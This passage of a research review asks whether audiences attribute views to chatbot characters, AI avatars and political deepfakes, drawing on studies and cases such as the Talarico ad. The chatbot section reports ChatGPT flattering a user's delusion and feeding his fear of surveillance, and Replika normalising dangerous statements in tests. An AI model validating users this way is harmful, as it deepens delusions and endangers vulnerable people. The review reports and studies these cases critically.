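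- **Readers may miss the clues.** In the debate experiment, some debaters had instructions to attack Castro but gave a balanced speech. Participants rated these debaters' attitudes at about 40, almost the same as those of debaters who had defended Castro on instruction. People can therefore draw conclusions from a speaker who departs from the script, but only if they know what the script was.

A direct test would give every reader the same false claims and vary only whether the story exposes the narrator as a liar. None of the experiments above did this.

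The same problem arises when software reads a text aloud or turns a document into a conversation between two invented podcast hosts. The hosts can say "I think" or express surprise, which makes them sound like people with opinions. In the segregation experiment, listeners attributed a view to a man on tape even though they knew someone had paid him to record it. Listeners may do the same with a generated host if they take it for a person. If they know it is software, they may attribute the view to the document's author instead. Two hosts who agree could be especially misleading, because they sound like two people who reached the same conclusion independently, when one system may have written both parts.

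Researchers disagree about whether hearing a story makes it more persuasive than reading it. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found significant effects for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had a larger immediate advantage over non-narrative messages in print (0.23) than in audio and video (0.08), but the difference was not significant. Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference. These reviews mostly compare different stories in different media, so they cannot isolate the effect of a narrator's voice.

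### Chatbots that play characters

When a chatbot plays a character, the user helps write the scene, unlike in a novel or film. In *Between Puppet and Actor*, Sun and Gualeni (2025) describe such systems as something between a puppet, which its operator fully controls, and an actor, who improvises within a role. They suggest that users engrossed in a conversation may forget the system's designers, much as an audience can forget a play's director. They did not test this conceptual argument on users.

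On the platform Character.AI, users create characters by writing a name, a greeting and often a description, and a language model produces the characters' replies. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,468 of these character profiles and 2,078 Reddit posts. They did not interview users or read their private chats. The two main uses they found were intimate role-play and collaborative storytelling. Among the most popular characters, 63% of profiles set up an intimate relationship with the user and 22% involved violence or abuse. Some users on Reddit complained that the chatbots escalated sex and violence inappropriately, but many complained that the chatbots did not go far enough.

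These findings suggest that many users approach the conversations as fiction. Someone who chooses a character whose profile calls him violent and obsessive has more or less asked for threatening lines, and has little reason to think the company approves of threats. The same person might react differently if the character started praising a real political party, which the profile had not led them to expect. Kieserman and colleagues did not ask users whose views they thought the characters were expressing, and the users who posted did not agree on who was responsible for unwanted replies.

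Researchers could test this by adapting the Castro experiments. They would show everyone the same political remark by a chatbot character, telling some participants that the character's creator had instructed it to hold that view and others that it had received no such instruction. They would then ask participants what they think the creator, the company and the model believe. If people treat characters as they treat debaters, the instruction should weaken, but not remove, the impression that the model holds the view.

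Like the film experiments, Reddit posts about companion chatbots suggest that knowing something is artificial may not be enough to stop people from reacting to it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 posts about these chatbots, which are designed for continuing friendships or romances. Some posters felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a chatbot, as they might towards a person, even though they knew it was software. This study also analysed text without interviewing anyone. A language model judged which posts teenagers had probably written, and the researchers selected those that mentioned problems such as attachment and distress, so the results cannot show how common these feelings are. Feeling guilty towards a chatbot is also different from thinking that it believes what it says.

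Fiction is harder to tell apart from sincere conversation when nobody has announced a role-play. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, use the term "affirmative narration" for a pattern in long chatbot conversations. The user and the chatbot settle into roles from a familiar plot, and the chatbot then validates whatever the user contributes. Performers in improvised theatre also accept and build on each other's ideas, but they create tension as well, which the chatbots in these cases hardly did.

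One of their examples is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He named ChatGPT "Lawrence" and thought of it as a British butler, like the AI assistant in the *Iron Man* films. When he pointed out that he had not finished high school, the chatbot compared him to Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci. When security agencies ignored his warnings, it told him they were probably watching him. His delusion ended after he consulted another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Lawrence then wrote that "a lot of what we built was simulated".

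In the Castro experiments, the audience wondered whether a speaker believed a claim that someone else had assigned. Brooks supplied the mathematical ideas himself, but the chatbot convinced him they were a breakthrough and reassured him when he asked for a reality check. He came to trust its judgement of his work, even though he had named the character himself. A user in this position may mistake automatic validation for an independent opinion.

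Roine and colleagues did a literary close reading of published transcripts, press reports and court filings, including filings from lawsuits over users' deaths. This method can show how a character's authority builds over a conversation, but not how often this happens or whether the role-playing caused the belief. The cases are known because they went badly, and Brooks and the lawyers had their own reasons for choosing which messages to publish. Roine and colleagues also argue that training for engagement taught chatbots to use these plots, but transcripts alone cannot establish this.

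In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) report a more systematic test of what a companion character says. They tested the app Replika with nine simulated users, including some with depression, anxiety or eating disorders and one incel (a man from an online community known for its hostility to women). Across 25 risky scenarios, they classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The app often mirrored or normalised dangerous statements. Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of its replies and caring in 20.7%, while disapproval was almost absent.

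This test examined the app's output and did not measure how audiences interpret what a character says. Another language model played the users, so no person could feel encouraged by a reply or dismiss it as part of the character. The scenarios were chosen to provoke failures, so 15.2% does not estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful replies. Real users might well read a companion's constant warmth as approval, particularly if it never objects to anything. To find out, researchers would have to show people the replies and ask whether the character approved of what the user had said.

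## Does giving an AI message a face or a voice make it more convincing?

Software can read a chatbot's reply aloud or have a lifelike avatar deliver it on video. An avatar is a synthetic face or body that may depict a real person. In most experiments so far, avatars have changed how people judge the speaker more than what they believe or intend to do. The main exception is a Chinese experiment in which people were less inclined to have cancer screening when an avatar delivered the message than when the man it copied did.

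These experiments mostly measured credibility or persuasion. Only the Chinese one asked anything close to whether somebody stands behind the words.

### How much video adds to a transcript

Research on ordinary video gives a baseline. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested the responses of 7,609 Americans to 48 political adverts and 24 popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each clip, they randomly assigned participants to watch it, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or receive nothing.

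The researchers measured credibility and persuasion separately. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, they asked participants how strongly they believed he had really said that public college tuition should be free, and whether they agreed with him.

Compared with a transcript, video increased belief that the events had happened by 0.26 standard deviations for the adverts and 0.28 for the Covid-19 clips, but increased agreement with the message by only 0.08 and 0.11. If ratings follow a normal curve, the average viewer of an advert would be more certain that the events happened than about 60% of readers, but would agree with the message more strongly than only about 53%. Reading a transcript instead of nothing increased agreement by 0.07 and 0.14, about as much as video added to the transcript.

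Every clip had a larger video advantage for belief than any clip had for agreement. Outside the laboratory, the advantage for agreement could be even smaller, because a good article is more engaging than a transcript. But David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may attract more attention in a news feed. The experiment could not measure this because participants did not choose what to look at.

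Only part of this result should carry over to invented avatars. Unlike footage of Sanders, a clip of an invented presenter isn't evidence that a real person said the words. If viewers know the presenter is synthetic, video's larger advantage mostly disappears, and the small effect on agreement is the better guide to what an avatar adds. Copies of real politicians are different because viewers may take them as evidence that the politician spoke.

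### Who answers for what an avatar says

Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, compared an avatar with the man it copied. They filmed a man recommending screening for pancreatic cancer and used AI to make a digital copy of him that delivered the same message. In some videos he wore a white coat and appeared as Dr Huang, a hospital oncologist. In others he wore casual clothes and appeared as Mr Huang, a short-video blogger. Each of the 211 Chinese participants watched one video.

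Participants who saw the avatar were less inclined to have the screening than those who saw the real man (5.44 versus 5.80 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations). The researchers had told everyone that the human speaker wrote the message, so participants had no reason to think a machine had come up with the medical advice.

To explain the gap, the researchers measured *perceived communicative responsibility*, which is how far an audience thinks a speaker has to answer for a message. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how responsible the communicator was for:

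- the validity of the information
- its accuracy
- its potential impact

The avatar scored lower than the man, and the drop was almost three times as large for the doctor as for the blogger (standardised effects of 0.54 and 0.19). Wang and colleagues argue that the doctor's avatar falls further short because people expect a doctor, more than a blogger, to take responsibility for medical advice.

Lower responsibility ratings were associated with weaker intentions to have the screening, and statistically they accounted for a little over half of the avatar's effect (0.12 of 0.22). When the researchers also allowed for warmth, trustworthiness, expertise and other impressions, the figure fell to 0.06 but was still the largest of the group. These ratings do not prove that perceived responsibility caused the difference in intentions, because the researchers did not vary it. Participants whom the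 video had already convinced might have rated the speaker more highly afterwards.

Of the measures used in experiments on AI avatars, this one is the closest to perceived endorsement. People usually expect the principal of a statement, in Goffman's sense, to answer for it. Here the avatar was only the animator, and Dr Huang was both author and principal. Wang and colleagues conclude that audiences do not transfer his accountability to the avatar.

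However, the questions were about "the communicator", which someone who had just watched an avatar could have taken to mean the software. That person might think software can't be responsible for anything and still believe that Dr Huang fully endorses the advice. The researchers would have needed to ask about him separately to find out whether the avatar made his endorsement seem weaker.

People who give a message a low responsibility score may still think someone agrees with it. For example, a friend who passes on a health tip may believe it, but few people would hold the friend responsible for its accuracy.

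### Less trusted but often as effective

In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori (2026) found that women trusted an avatar less than a human professional but were, overall, no less willing to follow its advice. The 373 participants, Italian-speaking women aged 40 to 74, saw a recommendation either to have a mammogram or to start psychotherapy. It came with either a stock photograph of a human professional or an avatar made from the same photograph and clearly identified as artificial. Participants also found the avatar eerier and slightly less accurate.

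That overall result combines two different results. For psychotherapy, the avatar produced stronger intentions than the human therapist, but it was available through an app, so participants may have preferred an easier way of getting help and not cared much about the face. The evidence was inconclusive for mammography, the half of the experiment about cancer screening, so the experiment doesn't rule out a drop like the one Wang and colleagues found.

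*AI Can Correct but Not Convince* reports a larger, preregistered experiment that measured belief instead of intention. The 996 participants watched a TikTok-style video containing health misinformation, followed by one of sixteen corrections or none. The presenter was a scientist or an influencer, either human or AI-generated, and spoke in a neutral or emotional style. The corrections reduced belief in the misinformation by about 25%, with no significant difference between human and AI presenters.

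Participants nevertheless found the human presenters more credible and trustworthy, and were more willing to share their videos. People inclined to defer to AI did not show this preference for humans. Whether the presenter was a scientist or an influencer made no difference. An AI presenter might therefore correct each viewer's belief as well as a person would but reach fewer viewers, because fewer people would share the video.

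Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, tested whether it matters how human an avatar looks. They asked 650 Americans to imagine having dental implant surgery and then watching a video of aftercare instructions from their dentist. A real woman, a lifelike avatar or a cartoon avatar presented the same script. Some participants who saw an avatar learned beforehand that AI had generated the video. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to follow the instructions and to return to the same dentist.

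| Presenter | Would follow the instructions | Would return to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Real woman | 6.52 | 6.48 |
| Lifelike avatar, not disclosed as AI | 6.53 | 6.32 |
| Lifelike avatar, disclosed as AI | 6.36 | 6.17 |
| Cartoon avatar, not disclosed as AI | 6.27 | 5.97 |
| Cartoon avatar, disclosed as AI | 6.42 | 6.16 |

Without disclosure, the lifelike avatar did not differ significantly from the real woman in how willing it made participants to follow the instructions or return to the dentist. The cartoon avatar did worse on both, by 0.28 standard deviations for following the instructions and 0.53 for returning. When participants knew about the AI, both avatars made them less willing to return than the real woman did, but not significantly less willing to follow the instructions. Participants understood the instructions about equally well in every version.

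People seem to have judged the advice separately from the dentist who used an avatar to deliver it. Aftercare instructions are much the same whoever reads them out, but the choice of presenter may suggest how the dentist treats patients. So the way a message is presented can affect the reputation of the organisation behind it more than it affects how people judge the message. The scores for following instructions were also close to the maximum of 7, so any avatar had little room to do better than the real woman.

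Almost-human avatars often seem eerie, but they can still be persuasive. In *Creepy, but Persuasive*, 441 participants played the patient in a consultation with a virtual doctor. The doctor's bedside manner predicted whether they would follow the advice, but how eerie the doctor seemed did not.

### Processing fluency and suspicion

People may find video more believable than text because of *processing fluency*, the feeling that something is easy to take in. People can mistake this ease for a sign of truth, perhaps because information that is easy to process feels familiar. Earlier researchers found that people were more inclined to believe easily read text and clearly recorded speech. Wittenberg and colleagues suggested that video may benefit in the same way. If so, a claim could seem truer in a smooth synthetic voice than in a glitchy one, even if the audience doesn't think about who is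 speaking.

In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues tested this idea in three preregistered experiments with a lesson about viruses. In the first, 333 Americans saw either the original video or one with a semi-transparent copy of the picture laid over it. As the fluency explanation predicts, the distortion lowered the average ratings for ease of processing (from 86.7 to 57.2 out of 100) and for the lesson's credibility (from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7).

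The next two experiments did not support it. In the second, with 355 participants, the researchers used a fainter overlay, an echo on the voice, or a one-second delay between picture and sound. None of these made the lesson significantly less credible than the original. In the third, 365 participants saw the original or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, or both. Credibility fell significantly only when both were synthetic, from 6.18 to 5.64, but participants did not find that version harder to process, and they learned as much from it.

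Suspicion may explain the drop better. When both face and voice were synthetic, 54% of participants thought someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% for the original. People who thought so tended to find the lesson less credible (a correlation of −0.40). The causation could also run the other way, because viewers who doubt a lesson may look for signs of tampering.

Wegmann and colleagues made these videos in 2023 by animating a small, low-resolution portrait. Avatars made with newer tools should have fewer visible flaws, so they may arouse less suspicion, though not among viewers who already know the avatars are synthetic.

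### Voice and text in conversation

Most of these experiments replaced a human presenter with a synthetic one. To find out what a face or voice adds to a chatbot, researchers need to compare it with text. Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, did this with 92 participants, who talked for about seven minutes with an AI version of their older selves, presented as a text chatbot, a voice, or an avatar with the participant's own artificially aged face. A control group talked to a neutral voice chatbot.

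The text, voice and avatar formats all strengthened participants' sense of connection with their future selves compared with the control, and did not differ significantly from one another. The avatar produced the largest gain in how vividly participants imagined their future selves, at 1.08 points over the control, compared with 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text. But its 0.22-point lead over text is smaller than the standard error of the avatar estimate (0.27). With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

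Participants who found the conversation more persuasive felt more connected to their future selves (r = 0.39), and the researchers concluded that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than its format. But this is also a correlation, and someone who came away feeling moved would probably have described the conversation as persuasive whatever the cause.

The format also changed what people talked about. Career planning accounted for 52.6% of the themes in text conversations, while voice and avatar conversations contained more reflection on life in general. People may say different things to a voice than they type, and the chatbot responds to what they say, so the format of a live conversation can change the chatbot's words too. To isolate the effect of the voice, a researcher could record one conversation and present it to other people as audio or as a transcript.

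Experiments on spoken AI persuasion do not always compare speech with text. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), AI systems changed people's opinions more than control conversations did, both in a typed debate with 32 people and in a spoken one with 24. The researchers did not test the two formats against each other, and participants in the spoken debate could also read a transcript, so the results do not show whether the voice made the AI more persuasive.

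The effect may also depend on which voice is used. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which human narrators made audiobooks more credible and persuasive than AI narrators did. They cite another in which an AI voice, because it sounded frightening, made people more worried about climate change than a human voice did. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, argue from a field experiment that companies should match a chatbot's voice to the social context instead of looking for one voice that works everywhere.

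The avatar's apparent gender can also matter. In a second experiment with 256 people, Benadof and colleagues found that women were slightly more willing to follow dental instructions from a male avatar than from a female one (6.69 versus 6.37). The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and men showed no clear preference.

### A chatbot's personality without a face

A chatbot can seem to have a personality through its wording alone. This is a useful comparison with faces and voices, although it isn't strictly a wrapper, because the words change. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 360 people in the EU and the UK chatted for three minutes with a text chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The researchers instructed the chatbot to sound optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, which produced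 eight personalities. Participants then divided a virtual €10 between the wildlife charity and one they already preferred.

Participants trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them, but tended to give more to the charity. The donation result should be interpreted with caution, because the eight personalities as a whole had no effect on donations and participants were not giving away their own money.

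The pessimistic chatbots also said different things, because they were instructed never to mention hope and to concentrate on loss and death. People may have given more because the animals' situation sounded desperate, not because of the chatbot's gloomy personality. In a separate check with 193 people, 88.6% correctly identified whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59.1% could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an authoritative chatbot is more persuasive.

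### Why the results differ

The experiments compared avatars with different things, which makes some of their results look more contradictory than they are.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Judgement of the speaker or message | Belief or intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Avatar and video of the same man | Speaker less responsible | Weaker intention |
| Sartore and Signori | Avatar and photograph of a professional | Speaker eerier and less trusted | Intention no weaker overall |
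| *AI Can Correct but Not Convince* | AI and human presenters | AI less trusted | Same reduction in false belief |
| Benadof and colleagues | Undisclosed lifelike avatar and real woman | Equally clear and useful | Similar intention |
| Albrecht and colleagues | Avatar, voice and text chatbots | No clear difference in quality | Similar connection with future self |

Only Albrecht and colleagues tested adding a face to a text chatbot. The others tested whether anything is lost when an avatar replaces a person. A hospital may make its advice less persuasive by replacing a doctor's video with an avatar, as Wang and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that adding an avatar to a printed leaflet would have the same effect.

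The studies also compared avatars with different human presentations. Wang and colleagues' participants watched a man speak, while Sartore and Signori's saw a still photograph of a stranger. A photograph conveys much less of a person's manner than a film, so an avatar may have been at less of a disadvantage against it. A still avatar also has no odd movements or unnatural voice to show that it is artificial.

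Disclosure is a less convincing explanation for the difference between these two studies, because participants in both knew about the AI. In an earlier version of their paper, Sartore and Signori suggested that full disclosure explained why their avatar had not reduced intentions, whereas other researchers had concealed the AI or only partly signalled it. But Wang and colleagues also labelled their avatar videos as AI-generated, and they excluded participants who could not identify the speaker correctly.

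Neither study included an undisclosed avatar, so neither can separate the effect of a synthetic face from the effect of knowing it is synthetic. The dental experiment did include one, and its results suggest that disclosure has a modest effect. Participants who knew the lifelike avatar was AI were about 0.15 points less willing to return to the dentist than those who had not been told. But the researchers' main tests compared each avatar with the real woman, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

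Trusting a speaker and acting on the message are different outcomes. Sartore and Signori argue that when a person's own health is at stake, the content of the advice matters more than who gives it, but they did not measure how much participants had at stake. Their argument also does not explain why an avatar weakened intentions to be screened for pancreatic cancer, a disease at least as serious as anything in their study.

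How much people need to rely on the speaker may matter more. Most patients already expect to follow aftercare instructions, so they have little need to trust whoever reads them out. Wang and colleagues chose pancreatic cancer partly because the public knows little about it, and their participants rated their familiarity with it at only 3.08 out of 7. Someone who has never considered a test has less to judge the advice by, apart from the person giving it, and may care more about whether that person will take responsibility for it.

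## What changes when the face and voice belong to a real person?

Unlike an invented presenter, a politician or television host has a reputation to lose. A synthetic likeness, often called a deepfake, is an AI-generated copy of a real person's face or voice. It can make that person seem to approve of something in front of an audience that already has an opinion of them.

In several experiments with fake clips of politicians, viewers doubted the footage but still thought less of the politician. Researchers disagree about whether a fake video does more damage than the same falsehood in print. They have mainly measured credibility and how favourably viewers judge the politician. Few have measured perceived endorsement, which is whether viewers believe the politician holds the view expressed in the clip.

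### The James Talarico advertisement

On 11 March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans, released an online ad about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. For most of its 85 seconds, a lifelike copy of Talarico faces the camera and reads his old Twitter posts. A narrator opens and closes the ad by calling it a "dramatic reading". Dale reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that none of the committee's earlier deepfakes had shown a candidate talking so realistically for so long.

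Talarico really did write the posts, one in 2013 and the others in 2021. In the 2013 post, he recalled being the only teenage boy at Planned Parenthood's March for Women's Lives in 2004. In the 2021 posts, he called radicalised white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat in the country, announced that his office had added pronouns to its business cards, and said that in his faith God is non-binary.

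The committee invented the performance and the approval of the posts. In the NRSC's published transcript, the fake Talarico says "So true, so true" after the post about white men and introduces the one about business cards with "Oh I love this one too!" He calls another post touching and says he should have been a preacher. According to Dale, there is no evidence that the real Talarico said any of this.

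These additions change what the posts seem to prove. A screenshot of the post about white men would show that Talarico wrote it in 2021. He wrote it after a series of mass shootings of minorities, as Common Dreams pointed out in *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026). The ad leaves out the shootings and shows him delighted with the post in 2026. In Goffman's terms, Talarico was the author and principal of the posts when he published them. The committee wrote the new remarks but presented him as their principal. He may still agree with everything he posted, but the ad is not evidence that he does.

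The copied face and voice are a way of presenting Talarico's posts, but "So true" is a new statement. The political strategist Max Flugrath described other effects in The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*. A deep, echoing voice repeats phrases such as "white men", the text of the posts covers the fake Talarico's mouth, and a scream from a TikTok meme follows the line about the march. The committee plainly uses these effects to mock the posts, so only Talarico appears to approve of them, and viewers are unlikely to think that the committee does.

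A source familiar with the committee's thinking defended the ad to CNN, saying that "These are Talarico's real words" and that the ad had only visualised them, within legal and ethical limits. The source had no comment on the extra remarks. The defence is accurate about the posts but does not cover the added "So true", which makes him appear to agree with them today.

Critics objected to the likeness as well as the labelling. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told CNN that seeing a candidate read genuine tweets "lands differently" and could reasonably count as deceptive. His objection would apply even if the committee had added no remarks. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told Common Dreams that the AI watermark was "all but invisible".

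The notice, "AI GENERATED", was in the bottom right corner. It appeared in small text for about three seconds near the start, in smaller and fainter text for more than a minute while the fake Talarico spoke, and in slightly larger and darker text for the last five seconds. Farid missed it when he first watched the ad. Texas law makes it a crime to publish a deepfake meant to deceive people and influence an election, but only in the 30 days before the vote. The committee released its ad almost eight months before the vote.

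Other campaign ads departed further from what the candidate had said. Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, later released one in which a synthetic Talarico delivered remarks that the campaign had combined and partly reworded, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*. In Pennsylvania, a Republican ad had a fake Governor Josh Shapiro thank "big, beautiful data centers" for making the ad possible, as Solender reported in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026). Shapiro never said that. Even viewers who know that some AI ads quote real posts and others invent whole speeches can't tell from the likeness which kind they are watching.

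Talarico won the seat in November, as Cobler reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (2026). We can't tell from his victory whether the March ad hurt him, because nobody knows how he would have done without it. He had also run his own ads attacking the Republicans' use of AI. In *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, Shuham (2026) reported on a survey of 1,568 likely voters in which about nine in ten called it completely unacceptable to fabricate an opponent's speech with AI, even with a disclosure. But people who disapprove of the tactic may still be influenced by it.

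### Fake late-night monologues

The Talarico ad had a narrator and a faint notice, but the makers of a series of fake Jimmy Kimmel monologues tried to pass them off as real. Kimmel hosts a late-night talk show on the American network ABC and often jokes about politics. In the summer of 2026, while he was on holiday, dozens of AI-generated videos on YouTube showed him commenting on that week's news. LateNighter, a website that covers late-night shows, found them on at least half a dozen channels, with thumbnails that imitated his real show's. One video, about President Trump dozing off at a funeral, drew nearly 800,000 views in four days before it disappeared.

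The imitation was crude after the opening. The fake Kimmel gestured oddly and vanished after about ten seconds, and a cloned voice continued over news footage. The scripts contained few jokes and some basic errors. No audience reacted, which was a clue that no show had taken place, because the crowd's laughter is part of a real late-night show.

The familiar format probably helped viewers overlook such clues. Jed Rosenzweig, LateNighter's editor, said in NPR's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (2026) that the real Kimmel talks about politics all the time and that genuine clips of him appear online every day, so a fake has "a kind of camouflage." Hosts are also easy to copy because they mostly stand or sit in one place. Farid said he could often animate a single image and add a voice cloned from 15 seconds of audio. Rosenzweig has also found fakes of Jon Stewart.

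Viewers learn little about Kimmel from a fake in which he criticises Trump, since he already does that. But they may pick up false claims about the news, and give them more weight because a host they trust seems to be making them. The risk to Kimmel comes mainly from people who dislike the remarks. Rosenzweig worried that the fakes could harden the Trump administration's attitude while ABC was in a legal battle with the federal broadcasting regulator.

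Some comments under the videos thanked Kimmel for speaking the truth or for recording a monologue during his holiday. This evidence is anecdotal. LateNighter could not tell whether the commenters were real viewers or part of the scheme to attract views, and anyone who recognised the fake may have left without commenting. Admiring comments could still make the videos look genuine to later viewers, whoever wrote them.

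### Clips that viewers doubt can still hurt

In experiments with fake political clips, researchers can ask people directly what they believed. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) reports a 2021 experiment in which Michael Hameleers and three colleagues showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine or a fake political address. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appear to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch fake made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme speech against immigration.

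Petrova reported in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) that participants found the fakes far less believable than the genuine addresses, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician, partly because opponents' ratings were already so low. Participants' wider political beliefs did not change. For example, watching the fake Pelosi did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot.

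The researchers questioned participants three times over about a week. Seeing the Pelosi clip a second time damaged her reputation further but did not make the clip more believable. By the end of the week, the negative feelings towards both politicians had largely faded. A fact-check shown straight after the video made people less likely to believe it but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

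An Austrian experiment comes closer to measuring perceived endorsement. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed each of 802 people one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. All four used a real interview in which she stressed the importance of Christian values. One version had an accurate caption, while the other three had a false caption stating that she had openly admitted only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome.

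One of the three misleading posts left the interview itself unchanged. In another, the researchers cut in audio from other interviews where she really had said that Christian refugees were welcome. For the third, a deepfake, they hired a voice imitator and used an app to alter her lip movements, so that she seemed to say Christian refugees were "particularly welcome".

Participants then rated the post's credibility, whether von der Leyen favoured giving preference to Christian refugees, and her integrity, all on seven-point scales.

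| Version of the post | Credibility | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interview, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real interview, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Real interview with other real audio, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The published text gives 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but the confidence intervals and the overall average both imply 2.73, so the printed figure probably has two digits in the wrong order.)

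The deepfake was the least credible version. But compared with people who saw the accurate post, those who saw the deepfake were more inclined to think that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees, by 0.54 points, and rated her integrity 0.52 points lower. The false caption alone had no significant effect on either judgement.

In the version with audio from other interviews, von der Leyen had really spoken the words, but belief that she favoured Christian refugees rose by 0.78 points when they were moved into a different interview. The deepfake's invented sentence had no larger effect. This matters for the NRSC's defence because using someone's real words does not guarantee an accurate impression of what they think.

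The question of whether von der Leyen favours Christian refugees is about her position, so it measures something close to perceived endorsement. However, it was a single question, and its wording resembled what participants had just heard, so some may have been reporting the clip's content rather than their own conclusion about her. Three broader false claims, such as that EU rules give special benefits to refugees from Christian countries, did not become more believable.

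### Does a fake video do more damage than text?

The experiments with Pelosi, Buma and von der Leyen mainly compared fakes with genuine footage. They show that a fake can hurt a politician, but a false headline might have done just as much harm.

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, presented the same falsehood in several formats to about 5,750 Americans and found that video made it barely more convincing. In autumn 2020, participants scrolled through a news feed that might include an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a former Democratic presidential candidate. The researchers made the deepfake videos with industry partners and a professional actor. The scandal deceived 42% of those who watched it, 44% of those who heard it and 42% of those who read it, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other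 fake news, research finds*.

The video also made people feel more negative about Warren, but not significantly more than the fake audio, the fake text or an ordinary attack ad did.

Dan (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, based on an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for the politician, but text-only fakes did not. It made no difference whether the video was made with AI or simple editing.

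How well viewers already know the politician may explain part of the disagreement. Many Americans already had firm views about Warren in 2020, whereas Dan's politician was fictitious, according to Weikmann and colleagues. Viewers who first encounter a politician in a scandal video have only that video to judge the politician by. That could also explain why a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced or removed the damage in Dan's experiment but did not help Pelosi or Buma. Nobody has tested this by attributing the same scandal to a famous politician and an unknown one.

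In a smaller Irish experiment, Gillian Murphy and colleagues found that format affected memory more than votes (Hedrih, *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 2025). An undergraduate with no special training made the most convincing deepfakes he could of two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. The researchers asked 443 people whether they remembered the invented events. Six per cent said they did after reading the story as text, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after one made with a paid service.

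The effects on voting intentions did not follow this order. The paid-for deepfake reduced participants' desire to vote for Harris by 23%, but an audio-only version reduced it by 31%. None of the fakes about McDonald affected her support. Once the researchers asked participants to look for a fake story, between 76% and 78% identified it. But a third also called a true story fake, so some of the correct answers may have come from general suspicion.

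*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, describes two more experiments in which people found false messages more vivid and credible as deepfakes than as text or text with photographs. The evidence so far suggests that a synthetic likeness can be more damaging than print, particularly when the audience knows little about the person it depicts. It doesn't support a general rule that synthetic likenesses are more damaging.

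### Why reputations suffer when credibility is low

A low average credibility score doesn't mean that everyone is certain the clip is fake. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that Pelosi sympathised with the rioters has some reason to think less of her. As a rough model:

expected damage = probability that the clip is genuine × damage if it is genuine

Suppose, as an invented example, that viewers think a mildly embarrassing clip of a politician has a 60% chance of being genuine and would lower their rating of the politician by 0.5 points if it were. The expected damage is 0.3 points. An outrageous clip might have only a 20% chance of being genuine but would lower the rating by 3 points if it were, so its expected damage is 0.6 points, twice that of the more believable clip.

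*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants found a plausible deepfake of a prominent Democrat much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones damaged the politician's standing more.

Partial belief can't explain everything, though, because the fact-check that made people less likely to believe the Pelosi and Buma clips did not restore any of the politicians' standing. In the Austrian experiment, credibility did not account for the fakes' effect on what people thought von der Leyen believed. However, Weikmann and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and they measured everything in one sitting.

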